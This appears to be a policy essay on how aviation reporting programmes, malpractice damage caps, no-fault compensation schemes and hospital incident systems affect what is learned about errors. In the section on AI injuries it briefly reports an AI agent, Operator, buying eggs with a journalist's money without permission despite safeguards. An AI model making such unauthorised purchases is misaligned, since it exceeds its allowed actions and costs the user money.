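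In 2012 the FAA changed how it learned about aircraft that flew too close together. Staff could now report these cases without fear of punishment, but according to Bellamy (2013), the FAA had also begun to record violations of its separation rules automatically. Recorded cases rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in a year, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA attributed the increase to better reporting, not to more dangerous flying. If that is right, the old system had missed more than half of the cases, but the totals don't show how many of the extra ones came from staff reporting more openly and how many from automatic recording.

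These episodes leave little doubt that protection affects how many reports arrive. They also suggest that who reads the report matters more than whether the FAA waives the penalty. Reports multiplied when NASA replaced the FAA as their recipient and when Denmark made them confidential, and they held up when the FAA cut back its waiver, which largely fits Reynard's view. But the FAA kept much of the waiver in 1979, so nobody knows what would have happened if Bond had abolished it.

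### What the extra reports contained

More reports are useful only if they contain new information. Bond told Congress that the FAA's regional directors unanimously agreed ASRS had given them no significant information they lacked, and that much of its data was nearly a year old. But the directors were judging a rival source that sometimes embarrassed their agency.

Eisenbraun describes a case from a moonless night near Las Vegas, when a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then steered him towards high ground. The pilot had to ask at least three times before anyone told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind that NASA had received. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. Nobody had been hurt, so there was nothing to sue over and no crash for the NTSB to investigate.

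Examples like this show that some reports reveal hazards, but not how many do, or whether reports that people file only because they are protected are as good as the rest. The number of reports per alert gives a rough indication. In roughly its first four years, ASRS issued more than 700 alerts from over 25,000 reports, or about one for every 36 reports. In February 2026, it issued 36 alerts and received 8,846 reports, or one for every 246. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, ASRS issued 130 alerts in its first three months, or about 43 a month. Between those first months and February 2026, monthly alerts fell slightly while monthly reports rose about eighteenfold.

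The later reports could still have been useful. Several people may report the same hazard, and NASA uses alerts mainly for things like bad charts and faulty equipment, whereas most reports describe human error. Lessons about error are more likely to end up in its newsletter or research. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight. It also says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". A better test would be to take a sample of reports and check which hazards the FAA had already found through inspections, radar or crash investigations, but Bond offered only his directors' opinions.

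Confidentiality also limits what anyone can learn from a report, because nobody can ask the reporter more questions when a pattern emerges years later. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a 1997 paper, named the limits that come with immunity and confidentiality as a main obstacle to improving the programme.

### Why the counts are not accident rates

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to NASA. It received about 400 a month in 1976, but the increase is not evidence that flying has become many times more dangerous.

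ASRS data cannot provide an accident rate because they lack a consistent definition of an accident, a full count of accidents and a measure of how much flying took place. People choose whether to report, several people can report the same event, and NASA does not verify their accounts. Even a term like "near miss" can be defined loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety* explained that the FAA's separate database of near mid-air collisions counted any event that a pilot believed was a near collision, whatever the actual distance between the aircraft.

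The totals also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA told federal officials that some airlines send their employees' safety reports to ASRS electronically. A new data link can therefore raise the count even if no one has become more open. The mix of reporters has changed too. Controllers sent about as many reports as pilots in the early years, but only 3% of the total in February 2026. They now have their own programme, one of at least eight that Wei and Heim count at the FAA, so anyone who looked only at ASRS might think controllers had stopped reporting.

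Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of incidents a reporting system misses. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. With such an estimate, researchers can use a change in the number of reports to detect a change in the hazard. But a pilot's moment of confusion may leave no trace outside the pilot's memory, so nobody has a second count to compare with the reports.

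## Malpractice reform: what happened to care when lawsuits became harder

Since the 1970s, American states have changed the legal risks doctors face by limiting what injured patients can win in court. Researchers studying these changes mostly counted injuries, deaths and medical tests, whereas when governments relaxed penalties in aviation, somebody usually counted the incident reports. The malpractice studies therefore provide evidence on whether lawsuits make doctors more careful, but much less on whether lawsuits uncover errors or lead people to hide them.

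### How caps work

A patient who wins a malpractice case can receive economic damages for costs such as medical bills and lost wages, and noneconomic damages for pain and suffering. Many states cap the noneconomic damages. If a jury awards $300,000 for bills and wages and $1 million for pain, a cap of $250,000 cuts the total from $1.3 million to $550,000. California set that cap in 1975 and never adjusted it for inflation. According to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*, a newer law is raising it to $750,000 by 2033, or $1 million if the patient died.

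Noneconomic damages usually make up more than half of a malpractice award. Patients' lawyers mostly work for a share of the award, so a cap on these damages makes some cases not worth taking, especially when the patient is a child or a pensioner with no wages to lose. If no one sues, there is also no discovery, the legal process for obtaining evidence from the other side. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews studies of how caps and general reform packages affected claims, insurance premiums and doctors' sense of risk. Among the better-designed studies, ten results showed a fall in malpractice risk, three showed no clear change and none showed a rise.

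Some states adopted caps on malpractice damages and others didn't, so researchers can compare how care changed in the two groups over the same years. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose infections fall by 10% in states without caps but by only 2% in states that adopt them. Researchers would attribute the gap of eight percentage points to the caps, assuming that infections would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups. That assumption may be wrong, because states tend to adopt caps when insurance premiums are soaring and doctors are threatening to leave.

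### More injuries after caps in five states

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals increased after states adopted damage caps. They compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with 26 states that didn't. They identified injuries by applying 22 safety measures from a federal health agency to hospital discharge records from 1999 to 2010. The measures cover events such as a surgical instrument left inside a patient or a bloodstream infection from a catheter.

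The estimated increase varied between drafts. *Big Data and Deterrence* (Engstrom, 2015) reported 10% to 15% from an early version, and *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reported 16% from a 2020 version. Malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31% over the same period. The increase was in non-fatal events, and deaths did not rise.

The main uncertainty arises because only five states changed their law, all within three years of each other, even though the records cover a very large number of patients. Standard statistical methods can overstate precision in that situation. Zabinski and Black used methods meant to correct for this, and the increase was consistent across states and safety measures. But they conceded that some other change in health care or regulation might have caused the increase.

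The large effect of caps is also somewhat surprising. Engstrom points out that malpractice insurance pays most awards and that a doctor's own record of claims usually doesn't change the premium. A careless doctor therefore bears little of the financial cost even without a cap. Hospitals may respond more than individual doctors. Black told Relias Media that hospitals might invest less in safety after a cap, and that doctors might take on riskier procedures.

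### When the law asks for better care

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used national samples of hospital records from 1979 to 2005, which cover the many damage caps states adopted in the 1980s. They found no clear decline in care after caps. They also studied the switch from a local to a national standard of care, which about 14 states made during the period. Malpractice law generally requires doctors to do what other doctors customarily do, and many states once judged them only against doctors in the same area. If every doctor in a region gave poor care, the law gave them little reason to improve.

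The table gives the estimates from the simplest version of each analysis. A rise in any of these measures means worse care. The middle column shows the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the largest increase consistent with the data.

| Measure | Change after a cap | Upper end of the range | Change after a national standard, in states that started with worse care |
|---|---|---|---|
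| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% | −7.6% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | +4.9% | −47.4% |
| Avoidable admissions where doctors have little discretion | −0.5% | +4.3% | −54.5% |
| Severe tears in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% | −12.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% | −40.3% |

Cancer screening, which often comes up in lawsuits over missed diagnoses, also barely changed after caps. The data rule out a fall of more than 4% in any of the screening rates.

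The effects of the national standard look large, but their size depends on which controls are used. When Frakes and Jena controlled for other differences between states, the fall in avoidable admissions shrank from 47% to 22%, while the fall in severe tears grew from 13% to 29%. States that start with poor care often improve anyway, but Frakes and Jena found no sign that these states were catching up before the law changed. This makes the direction of the result more believable than any one figure. In states that started with better care, where the new standard arguably permitted worse care, most measures barely changed. The version published in 2016 reached the same broad conclusions.

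Frakes and Jena suggest that the national standard may have worked partly by informing doctors. A doctor who underestimates the value of a treatment may learn from the new legal standard that doctors elsewhere use it routinely. Liability could then spread knowledge without any lawsuit, although the study can't separate this effect from that of doctors' fear of being sued.

### Patients who could not sue

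A cap only reduces liability, but Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied a setting that removed it for some patients. Active-duty service members can't sue for malpractice over care at a US military hospital, but their family members can, and both groups can sue over care at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber could therefore check whether care differed more between the two groups at military hospitals than at civilian ones.

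Frakes and Gruber used about 2.45 million hospital records from 2003 to 2013. Patients on base might have differed from patients elsewhere, so they also studied the closure of 15 military hospitals, which pushed many service members into civilian care and gave them the right to sue. Both approaches suggested that immunity reduced the amount of inpatient care by about 5%. The estimate depends on the method and the patients. For conditions that couldn't wait, their appendix gives reductions of about 2% to 4%.

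The reduction was much larger for diagnostic tests, which fell by 22% according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). This is the closest any of the three studies comes to measuring knowledge, because a test records something about the patient that nobody would otherwise know. In the missed-cancer case, an extra scan might have revealed the tumour while it was still treatable. But a test shows little about why an earlier doctor made a mistake, and many of the extra tests may have found nothing useful.

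Frakes and Gruber looked at deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents, and found no measurable harm from immunity from lawsuits. NBER's summary says the results on health are not conclusive. Service members are healthier than most patients, so skipping a test may be safer for them, and military doctors are more often salaried, so they may have less to gain from ordering one. The same doctors also treat family members, who can sue. If they carry habits over from one group to the other, the study understates the effect of full immunity.

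### Why the reviews read the evidence differently

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and Studdert, *JAMA*, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Results were more mixed for other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, where five of 12 studies found a link in at least some analyses.

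The review included an early version of Zabinski and Black's study. Its overall findings differ from theirs partly because it counted results about deaths, and they found no rise in deaths either. A hospital can injure more patients without more of them dying, so the two findings are compatible. Zabinski and Black also found that harm rose gradually, so studies of the first years after a reform could have missed the increase.

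The reviewers also combined very different measures of liability, including caps, insurance premiums and the number of past claims. In an editorial published with the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, Sage and Underhill (2020) warned that this may have biased the review towards finding no effect. They noted that doctors tend to understand the law incompletely, and that their understanding doesn't reflect actual differences in their exposure to liability. Researchers who study a subtle change in state law may therefore learn little about what happens when doctors notice that the risk of a lawsuit has changed.

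Needleman, who argues against California's cap, objects to how the reviewers summarised the evidence. The studies varied too much to combine their estimates, so the reviewers counted how many found a statistically significant link. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and ten such studies can look like strong evidence that there isn't one. He adds that in all but one of the studies of legal reforms, the estimates were consistent with lower liability leading to worse care. But an estimate can be consistent with harm without being good evidence of it. Most of Frakes and Jena's estimates for caps were close to zero or pointed towards slightly better care, and they were precise enough to rule out large harm on the measures in the table.

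Frakes and Jena's result doesn't refute Zabinski and Black's, though. Frakes and Jena used hospital data that end in 2005, just as the last of the five states adopted its cap, and outside childbirth they left out surgical complications because liability might affect who has surgery. That possibility may also weaken Zabinski and Black's study. If surgeons accept riskier patients after a cap, complications can rise even though they operate as carefully as before.

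In their 2026 review, Courtemanche and Garuccio concluded that caps generally reduced the use of health care without making patients worse off, but the studies they list for care outside obstetrics had mixed results. Two found fewer accidental deaths, several found no clear change, and two found more harm, including Zabinski and Black's. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that a result of "no effect" may mean only that a study was too imprecise to find one. They also note that few of the studies correct for a recently discovered bias that can arise when states change their laws in different years. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded their work, and Frakes was an author of the *JAMA* review as well as of two of the studies above, so counting the papers overstates how much independent research there is.

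On balance, the evidence suggests that caps on damages have little effect on deaths and may increase less serious injuries. The finding on injuries depends heavily on one study of five states.

### More harm or more honest records?

If Zabinski and Black are right about the increase, the simplest explanation is that hospitals had less reason after caps to prevent errors they already understood. For example, a hospital can know how catheters cause infections and still cut the budget for preventing them. The increase therefore doesn't show that hospitals knew less about their errors after caps.

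Lost information could have contributed to the rise in harm, because fewer or smaller lawsuits give hospitals and insurers fewer files to learn from. The slow rise would fit a gradual loss of lessons and a gradual relaxation of standards equally well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what hospitals learned from lawsuits before and after the caps, which billing records don't show.

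The records could also mislead in the opposite direction, because safety indicators count only the complications that staff write down. If a cap made staff less afraid to record complications, the count would rise even if care hadn't changed. The finding on deaths fits this explanation, since a hospital can't easily leave a death out of its records. But the increase included events that often lead to lawsuits, such as instruments left inside patients, and events that seldom do, such as catheter infections. If staff were recording more because they feared lawsuits less, the count should have risen mainly for the first group.

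Engstrom notes that many experts expect liability to increase harm by leading people to hide mistakes. If that were the main effect of lawsuits, injuries should have fallen after caps were introduced, but none of the three studies found a clear improvement. Caps could still have made staff somewhat more open about mistakes, with a larger effect in the other direction from weaker incentives to prevent harm, so the studies don't show that fear of lawsuits has no effect on what people report.

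### Whether less liability brings more openness

Hyman and Silver examined the claim that lawsuits suppress error reporting and found no rigorous evidence for it. Much of the support came from doctors saying they feared lawsuits, which doesn't show that they would report more without them. This is a strong reason not to treat the effect as established, but weaker evidence that it doesn't exist, since few researchers had compared actual reporting under different levels of liability.

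Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed more than 2,600 doctors in Washington state, Missouri and Canada for *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients*. Malpractice suits are less common in Canada, but attitudes to disclosure were similar in both countries. About 98% of the doctors said that they should tell patients about serious errors. How likely doctors thought they were to be sued did not predict how strongly they supported disclosure. Support was somewhat stronger among Canadian doctors and among doctors who thought that disclosure made lawsuits less likely.

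The survey fits Hyman and Silver's view that medical culture matters more than the law. But when nearly everyone endorses a principle, their answers can't vary much with the law. Only 58% said they had ever disclosed a serious error to a patient, and the survey couldn't show how many of the others had made one. Telling a patient is also different from filing a report that other doctors can learn from.

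Apology laws try to encourage openness more directly. Most US states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, but most of them protect only expressions of sympathy. A doctor can safely say "I'm sorry this happened", but in most states a patient can still use "I'm sorry, I misread your scan" in court.

Studies of apology laws disagree about their effect on lawsuits. Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, found that the laws led to faster settlements and, for severe injuries, smaller payments. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, used claims from a national insurer that covered most of the doctors in one specialty. They found that the laws made lawsuits more likely and payments larger for doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, but had no clear effect for surgeons. An apology may alert patients to errors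 they would otherwise have missed, and this may happen less often after surgery because surgical errors tend to be more obvious.

If so, the apologies gave patients information that doctors had some reason to fear sharing. But both studies measured claims and payments, not whether doctors apologised more often after the laws passed or what they told their patients.

### Openness without immunity

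The University of Michigan's hospitals began trying another approach in 2001. When a patient was injured, the hospitals investigated, told the patient what they found, and offered an apology and compensation if the care had been inadequate. If they thought the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended it. Patients kept the right to sue.

Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, examined claims from 1995 to 2007. After the program began, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from about 16 months to less than a year, and the hospitals' liability costs also fell.

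The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may account for only part of the decline. Michigan also requires patients to give about six months' notice before suing, which gives hospitals time to investigate and make an offer. The university employed its own doctors and insured itself, so it could admit fault without having to persuade an outside insurer. Still, the results make it hard to argue that being honest about errors necessarily leads to many more lawsuits.

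A drop in claims doesn't show that the hospitals learned more. Claims could fall because patients received a full explanation, or because they received money sooner and stopped asking questions. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a literature review, concluded that programmes like Michigan's might reduce injuries as well as claims. It found only 14 documents that evaluated any kind of liability reform or related safety effort in obstetrics.

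A similar programme at the University of Illinois Hospital in Chicago provides more direct evidence. Lambert and colleagues (2016), in *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents*, found that the number of incident reports nearly doubled after it began, while claims fell by about half. Reporting rose even though patients could still sue. But the programme also encouraged staff to report incidents and investigated their reports, which may explain the increase more than any change in how much staff feared lawsuits.

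## No-fault compensation: what it records and what it leaves out

At the Michigan and Illinois hospitals, patients who rejected the hospital's explanation could still sue. No-fault compensation, which pays without proof of negligence, usually removes that option. Patients lose discovery along with the lawsuit, so the scheme's administrators have to learn about failures from their own claim files or from another body.

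No-fault compensation could produce more knowledge about injuries than lawsuits do, or less. People who could never have won a lawsuit may file a claim, which adds their injuries to the record. But the staff who handle the claim only need to know enough to decide whether to pay.

### New Zealand stops looking for error

New Zealand replaced malpractice suits with a government-funded scheme in 1974. A state agency, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), decides and pays claims. Patients can't sue for compensation, though courts may still award exemplary damages, which punish extreme misconduct.

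Between 1992 and 2005, the scheme still made some compensation depend on fault. According to *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, patients had to meet one of two tests, "medical error" or "medical mishap". Medical error was a failure to treat with reasonable care and skill, which is close to negligence. Medical mishap was a rare and severe result of proper treatment. Rare meant no more than 1% of cases, and severe meant death, more than 14 days in hospital or a significant disability lasting more than 28 days. A patient with a complication that occurs in 2% of operations therefore got nothing unless someone had made an error. ACC also had to report findings of error to the doctor's professional body, which gave doctors a reason to fight claims.

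In July 2005 "treatment injury" replaced both tests. A patient now has to show that treatment caused the injury and that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. For a bad reaction to a drug, nobody has to decide whether the doctor was careless. A claim for the missed cancer would be harder, because a failure to diagnose counts only if the doctor should have made the diagnosis. ACC's adviser would have to judge that much as a malpractice expert would.

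After the change, patients filed more claims and ACC accepted a larger share of them, which enlarged its database. In *No-Fault Compensation for Treatment Injury in New Zealand*, Wallis and Dovey (2011) used the 6,007 primary care claims from the first four years to study the type, severity and cause of injuries. American lawyers would have found few of these claims worth taking on.

ACC's *Supporting Patient Safety* (2017) reports 8,881 accepted claims in 2015/16, about one for every 530 residents, and gives separate figures for each public hospital district. At the same time, ACC announced that it would invest $45 million over five years in preventing such injuries. ACC pays for injured patients' care, so it saves money when hospitals injure fewer people.

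The files contain much less information about why things went wrong. In a claims database, the "cause" of an injury usually means the treatment that caused it, such as an antibiotic or an injection. The database may not show that the patient's allergy was listed on a screen the doctor never opened. A plaintiff's lawyer would want to know that, but ACC can often pay the claim without finding out.

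### Who still assigns responsibility

New Zealand moved the job of assigning responsibility to other bodies. Patients can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can demand documents and publishes reports, usually without naming individual doctors. Serious cases may go on to a disciplinary tribunal, and coroners investigate some deaths. ACC no longer makes findings of error, but it must tell the authorities when it believes someone poses a risk of harm to the public.

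Bismark and Paterson (2006), in *No-fault compensation in New Zealand*, judged that this arrangement pays more patients, pays them sooner and handles complaints and accountability more effectively than malpractice law. Paterson was the Health and Disability Commissioner at the time, so he was partly assessing his own office. The article is more persuasive where they admit weakness, and they call patient safety the scheme's "unfinished business". According to the Commonwealth Fund's summary, thirty years after the scheme began, New Zealand's hospitals were about as safe as those in other Western countries, ranking between Australia's and Britain's.

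That ranking can't show how the scheme affected safety, because countries also differ in how they train and pay doctors, how well they staff their wards and how carefully nurses record complications. In 2003 New Zealand spent $1,886 per person on health, while the United States spent $5,635. Nobody knows how safe New Zealand's hospitals would have been with malpractice suits. The ranking also came too early to test the 2005 reform.

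The scheme also misses most injuries, just as lawsuits do. Bismark and colleagues compared ACC's claims with a review of patients' medical charts. Only a small proportion of eligible patients received compensation, according to Scoop's *Kiwis reluctant to claim compensation*, and vulnerable groups were the least likely to claim. Research in Denmark, which also has a no-fault system, found the same. Many patients don't know that treatment caused their injury, and a more generous fund wouldn't change that. The ACC data come from before 2005, when the tests for compensation were stricter, so the gap may since have narrowed.

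### What a Swedish claim has to explain

The Nordic countries pay injured patients through patient insurance, which Sweden introduced in 1975. Swedish insurers decide whether an injury was avoidable by comparing the treatment with what an experienced specialist would have done, according to a legal adviser to the Swedish Patient Insurance Association quoted by Siegal, Mello and Studdert in *Adjudicating Severe Birth Injury Claims in Florida and Virginia* (2008). If a patient suffers nerve damage in a hip operation, the insurers consider what an experienced orthopaedic surgeon would have done, even if no such surgeon was in the hospital.

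Because of that question, the insurer has to find out more about the cause than New Zealand's does. To decide that an injury was avoidable, an adviser has to identify what someone could have done differently. The adviser can do this without condemning the doctor who was there. A junior doctor may have done everything one could expect of a junior doctor, and the lesson may be that the hospital should have had a specialist on call.

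A Swedish study shows that researchers can use such files to identify specific problems to fix, without a lawsuit. Berglund and colleagues (2008) read 472 claims from childbirth between 1990 and 2005 and identified 177 babies who had been severely deprived of oxygen because of substandard care. In 98% of those cases staff had failed to monitor the baby properly, and in 71% they had been careless with oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions.

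Löf, the insurer for Sweden's public healthcare, then worked with the country's obstetricians and midwives on a programme called Säker förlossning ("safe childbirth"). Maternity units assessed their own routines, and outside doctors and midwives visited to check them. The programme shows that an insurer can use claims for prevention when nobody is suing. Changes in the number of injured babies can't by themselves show whether it worked, because obstetric care was changing in other ways too.

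### Virginia's unread warnings

Virginia and Florida set up narrower funds in the late 1980s, when insurers were becoming reluctant to cover obstetricians. The funds pay for the care of children who suffer severe brain or spinal injuries at birth. If the doctor or hospital takes part in the fund, the family can't sue over a qualifying injury unless there is evidence of something like deliberate misconduct.

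Virginia's legislators worried that negligent doctors would escape notice, so the law sends every petition to the state's Board of Medicine and health department. The legislature's auditors, JLARC, found in their *Review of the Virginia Birth-Related Neurological Injury Compensation Program* (2003) that neither agency had sanctioned anyone and that in most cases officials had only read the petition. The 63 Board of Medicine files they examined showed follow-up interviews for only four births, one of them only because of an anonymous complaint about the same delivery. The health department had visited hospitals six times and had thrown away most of its files.

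The board's filing rules also made patterns hard to see, because once it closed a case as "no violation", it couldn't consider that case again when another petition named the same doctor. Doctors told JLARC that such injuries were once-in-a-lifetime events, yet six doctors had each been involved in two. Those doctors may have had bad luck or treated many high-risk pregnancies, but the board couldn't find out under its rules.

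Two years later, Siegal, Mello and Studdert interviewed people involved with the programmes, who similarly said that reviewers read the petitions but seldom investigated. The researchers favour replacing malpractice suits with administrative compensation, so they had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

Families also had trouble getting evidence. The most important record is the fetal monitoring strip, a printout of the heartbeat that can show when the baby was short of oxygen. Several parents told JLARC that hospitals "lost" the strips until a lawyer served a subpoena, and one said that getting the records "almost took an act of Congress". The auditors proposed that the commission that decides claims should presume a missing strip had shown distress.

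In a lawsuit, a presumption like that hurts whoever lost the evidence. Here it would help the family, but it might also suit the hospital, because a child who enters the fund can't sue. JLARC also proposed letting the commission fine hospitals that withheld or lost the records of a child whom the fund then accepted. Only the fine would give hospitals a clear reason to keep the strip.

No-fault compensation explains only part of this. Virginia's board could discipline doctors only for gross negligence or for endangering patients, and it also closed nearly all its other complaints about poor care without a hearing. But the fund did remove the family's lawyer, who would have kept asking questions. It also kept payments out of the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check when they hire. Insurers must report malpractice payments to the database, even when a case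 is settled quietly, but payments from the fund don't go into it.

Virginia's statute now requires the health department to investigate a petition about a hospital in the same way as any other complaint. It is unclear whether the department does so. Pennsylvania Legislative Budget and Finance Committee's *A Study Pursuant to Senate Resolution 27* (2026) notes that JLARC hasn't reviewed the fund since 2003 and that the committee couldn't determine how many of the 41 recommendations Virginia had adopted.

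Florida's law likewise requires a state agency to review each petition for possible discipline. State auditors examined the Florida fund in 2021, and the findings that made news were that it had denied claims arbitrarily and overspent on perks. *The jury is still in* (2000) found that families were still bringing lawsuits over severe birth injuries a decade after the fund opened.

The Pennsylvania study also suggests that no-fault schemes don't always bring in more injuries. New York has a birth-injury fund that requires a family to first win or settle a malpractice suit. From 2014 to 2024 it admitted 3.1 to 4.8 children a year per 10,000 births, while the rates for Virginia's and Florida's no-fault funds never rose above 1.4. New York's rate was higher because its fund covers a wider range of injuries. New Zealand's records are extensive for the same reason, as its scheme covers almost any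 injury from treatment.

### Vaccines: little discovery, but a separate alarm

In 1986 Congress created a compensation programme for people injured by vaccines. It has paid out over $4 billion (Haykel 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). Claimants bring their case against the government, and officials called special masters hear it. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it.

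Claimants have no right to discovery and get only what the special master orders. The manufacturer isn't a party, so its internal records seldom come up. Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 study of the programme, *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*, found that cases were often slow and adversarial, although Congress had wanted them to be quick and simple. Claimants could therefore spend years in a dispute without the access to documents that a lawsuit would have given them.

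The same law, however, required doctors to report certain injuries after vaccination, and since 1990 a national system has collected these reports. By July 1999 it had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. Health officials suspended the vaccine's use that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. A lawsuit would have taken years to reach discovery. Reports are a good way to detect that a product may be doing harm, but they can't show whether a manufacturer had seen the signs earlier and ignored them.

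### What asbestos suits added

Workers' compensation is the oldest large no-fault scheme in the United States. Employees injured at work receive benefits but can't sue their employer. By the 1930s some states were paying for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos dust. For decades workers fell ill and collected benefits, and the claims gave nobody a reason to search the manufacturers' files.

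Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas for 33 years, sued its manufacturers instead of his employers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that the manufacturers should have warned him. Thousands of suits followed, and discovery produced the documents that made the industry notorious. In 1935, the president of one manufacturer, Raybestos-Manhattan, had written to a lawyer at another, Johns-Manville, that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they would be. In 1949, Johns-Manville's doctor had advised against telling workers that their X-rays showed early signs of disease while they could still work.

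This is the strongest case for the claim that no-fault compensation loses knowledge, but it is weakened by the fact that scientists learned asbestos was dangerous without the letters. In 1930 Merewether and Price reported to the British government that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. In the 1960s Irving Selikoff and colleagues showed that American insulation workers were dying of cancer at high rates. *Borel* itself relied on published research of this kind. The letters emerged in 1977, five years after the federal government set its first permanent limit on workplace asbestos dust and four years after American consumption peaked.

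The lawsuits mainly added proof of who had known about the danger and what they had done about it. Some of this evidence also added to scientific knowledge. Manufacturers had paid for research at a laboratory in Saranac Lake, New York, on terms that let them control publication. In the 1940s, the laboratory's director found tumours in mice exposed to asbestos. He considered the result inconclusive, and the 1951 report left it out. Other scientists could have followed up the finding if they had known about it. Borel's own problem was that nobody had told him what was already in the medical journals.

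Workers' compensation was not the only cause of the delay. It never barred suits against manufacturers, but those suits failed for other reasons, including the difficulty of proving negligence and the decades that asbestos diseases take to appear. Lawsuits could also keep evidence hidden. In 1933 Johns-Manville settled 11 asbestosis cases on condition that the workers' lawyer brought no more. The fairest conclusion is that compensation claims recorded who was ill but left the companies' conduct unexamined, and that exposing that conduct took a party with a reason to look and the power to demand documents.

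### Paying for injuries caused by AI

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argued in 2021 that medical AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation. If a program misreads a scan and a doctor follows its advice, the patient might have to work out whether to blame the doctor, the hospital or the developer, and then prove negligence when nobody can fully explain the program's reasoning. A no-fault fund would pay the patient without settling who was to blame or whether they were negligent.

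Haykel, a policy analyst, sees the same advantage for harms caused by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. But he warns that developers may invest less in safety if a collective fund pays for the damage. He also warns that nobody yet has the data to set contributions to the fund, and suggests that a federal incident reporting programme could supply it.

One of Haykel's examples shows what such a fund might miss. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent such purchases. On his account, the administrators of a no-fault fund would need to verify only that the harm occurred and belonged to a covered category. They could refund the $31.43 and close the file without finding out why the safeguards had failed.

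A Swedish-style test would go further, because somebody would have to decide whether a better-designed agent would have asked first. Haykel also points to the federal oil spill fund, which pays victims at once and then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the spill. A fund like that has a financial reason to investigate, though it would need access to the developer's logs to learn much.

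## Hospitals: what lawsuits reveal that incident reports miss

No-fault schemes record many injuries but explain few of them. American hospitals have both lawsuits and incident reports, so researchers can compare what each reveals.

### Five sources in one hospital

Levtzion-Korach, Frankel and Alcalai (2010), in *Integrating Incident Data from Five Reporting Systems*, compared five sources of information at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two came from staff, who filed incident reports and took problems to the risk managers, who handle the hospital's insurance and legal claims. Two were patients' complaints and malpractice claims. The fifth was a programme in which executives walked round the wards and talked to staff about safety.

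Schwartz reports that almost 25% of the malpractice claims alleged an error in diagnosis or treatment, compared with 12% of patient complaints, 7% of reports to risk managers and 1.1% of incident reports. Executives heard about no such errors on their rounds. Communication problems appeared in 17% of claims and 5% of incident reports. But incident reports were better at revealing mislabelled specimens, and the executives' rounds were better at revealing problems with equipment and supplies.

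These figures are shares of each source's total, and hospitals receive far more incident reports than claims. If a hospital received 10,000 reports and 300 claims, the reports would include 110 errors of diagnosis or treatment and the claims would include 75. The study shows what kind of error each source tends to reveal, but not which source reveals more errors. The sources also covered different periods, 1996 to 2006 for the claims and 22 months for the rest of the data.

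*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) searched hospitals' incident reports, complaints and legal claims for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care and not by the patient's disease. Doctors had identified 498 of these events by reviewing 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Only 18 of the 498 appeared in the reports, complaints or claims. Staff had reported ten of the 18, and just one of those ten also appeared in a patient's complaint.

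Legal claims added nothing in the Dutch study, because the three patients who claimed over one of these events had also complained to the hospital. But the researchers counted only claims and reports from 2004, the year the patients were in hospital. This excluded patients who sued in later years, so the study provides little evidence about the errors that lawsuits might be best at revealing.

### Errors that surface after the patient leaves

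Staff can't report a misdiagnosis while they still believe it is correct. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, as with the missed lung cancer, another hospital may be treating the patient.

Hospital staff told Schwartz which errors they had first learned about from a lawsuit, and they named diagnostic errors more often than surgical ones. To check whether this was simply because so many lawsuits are about diagnosis, Schwartz looked at a study of malpractice payments. Among payments for hospital inpatients, 34% were for surgical errors and only 21% were for diagnostic errors.

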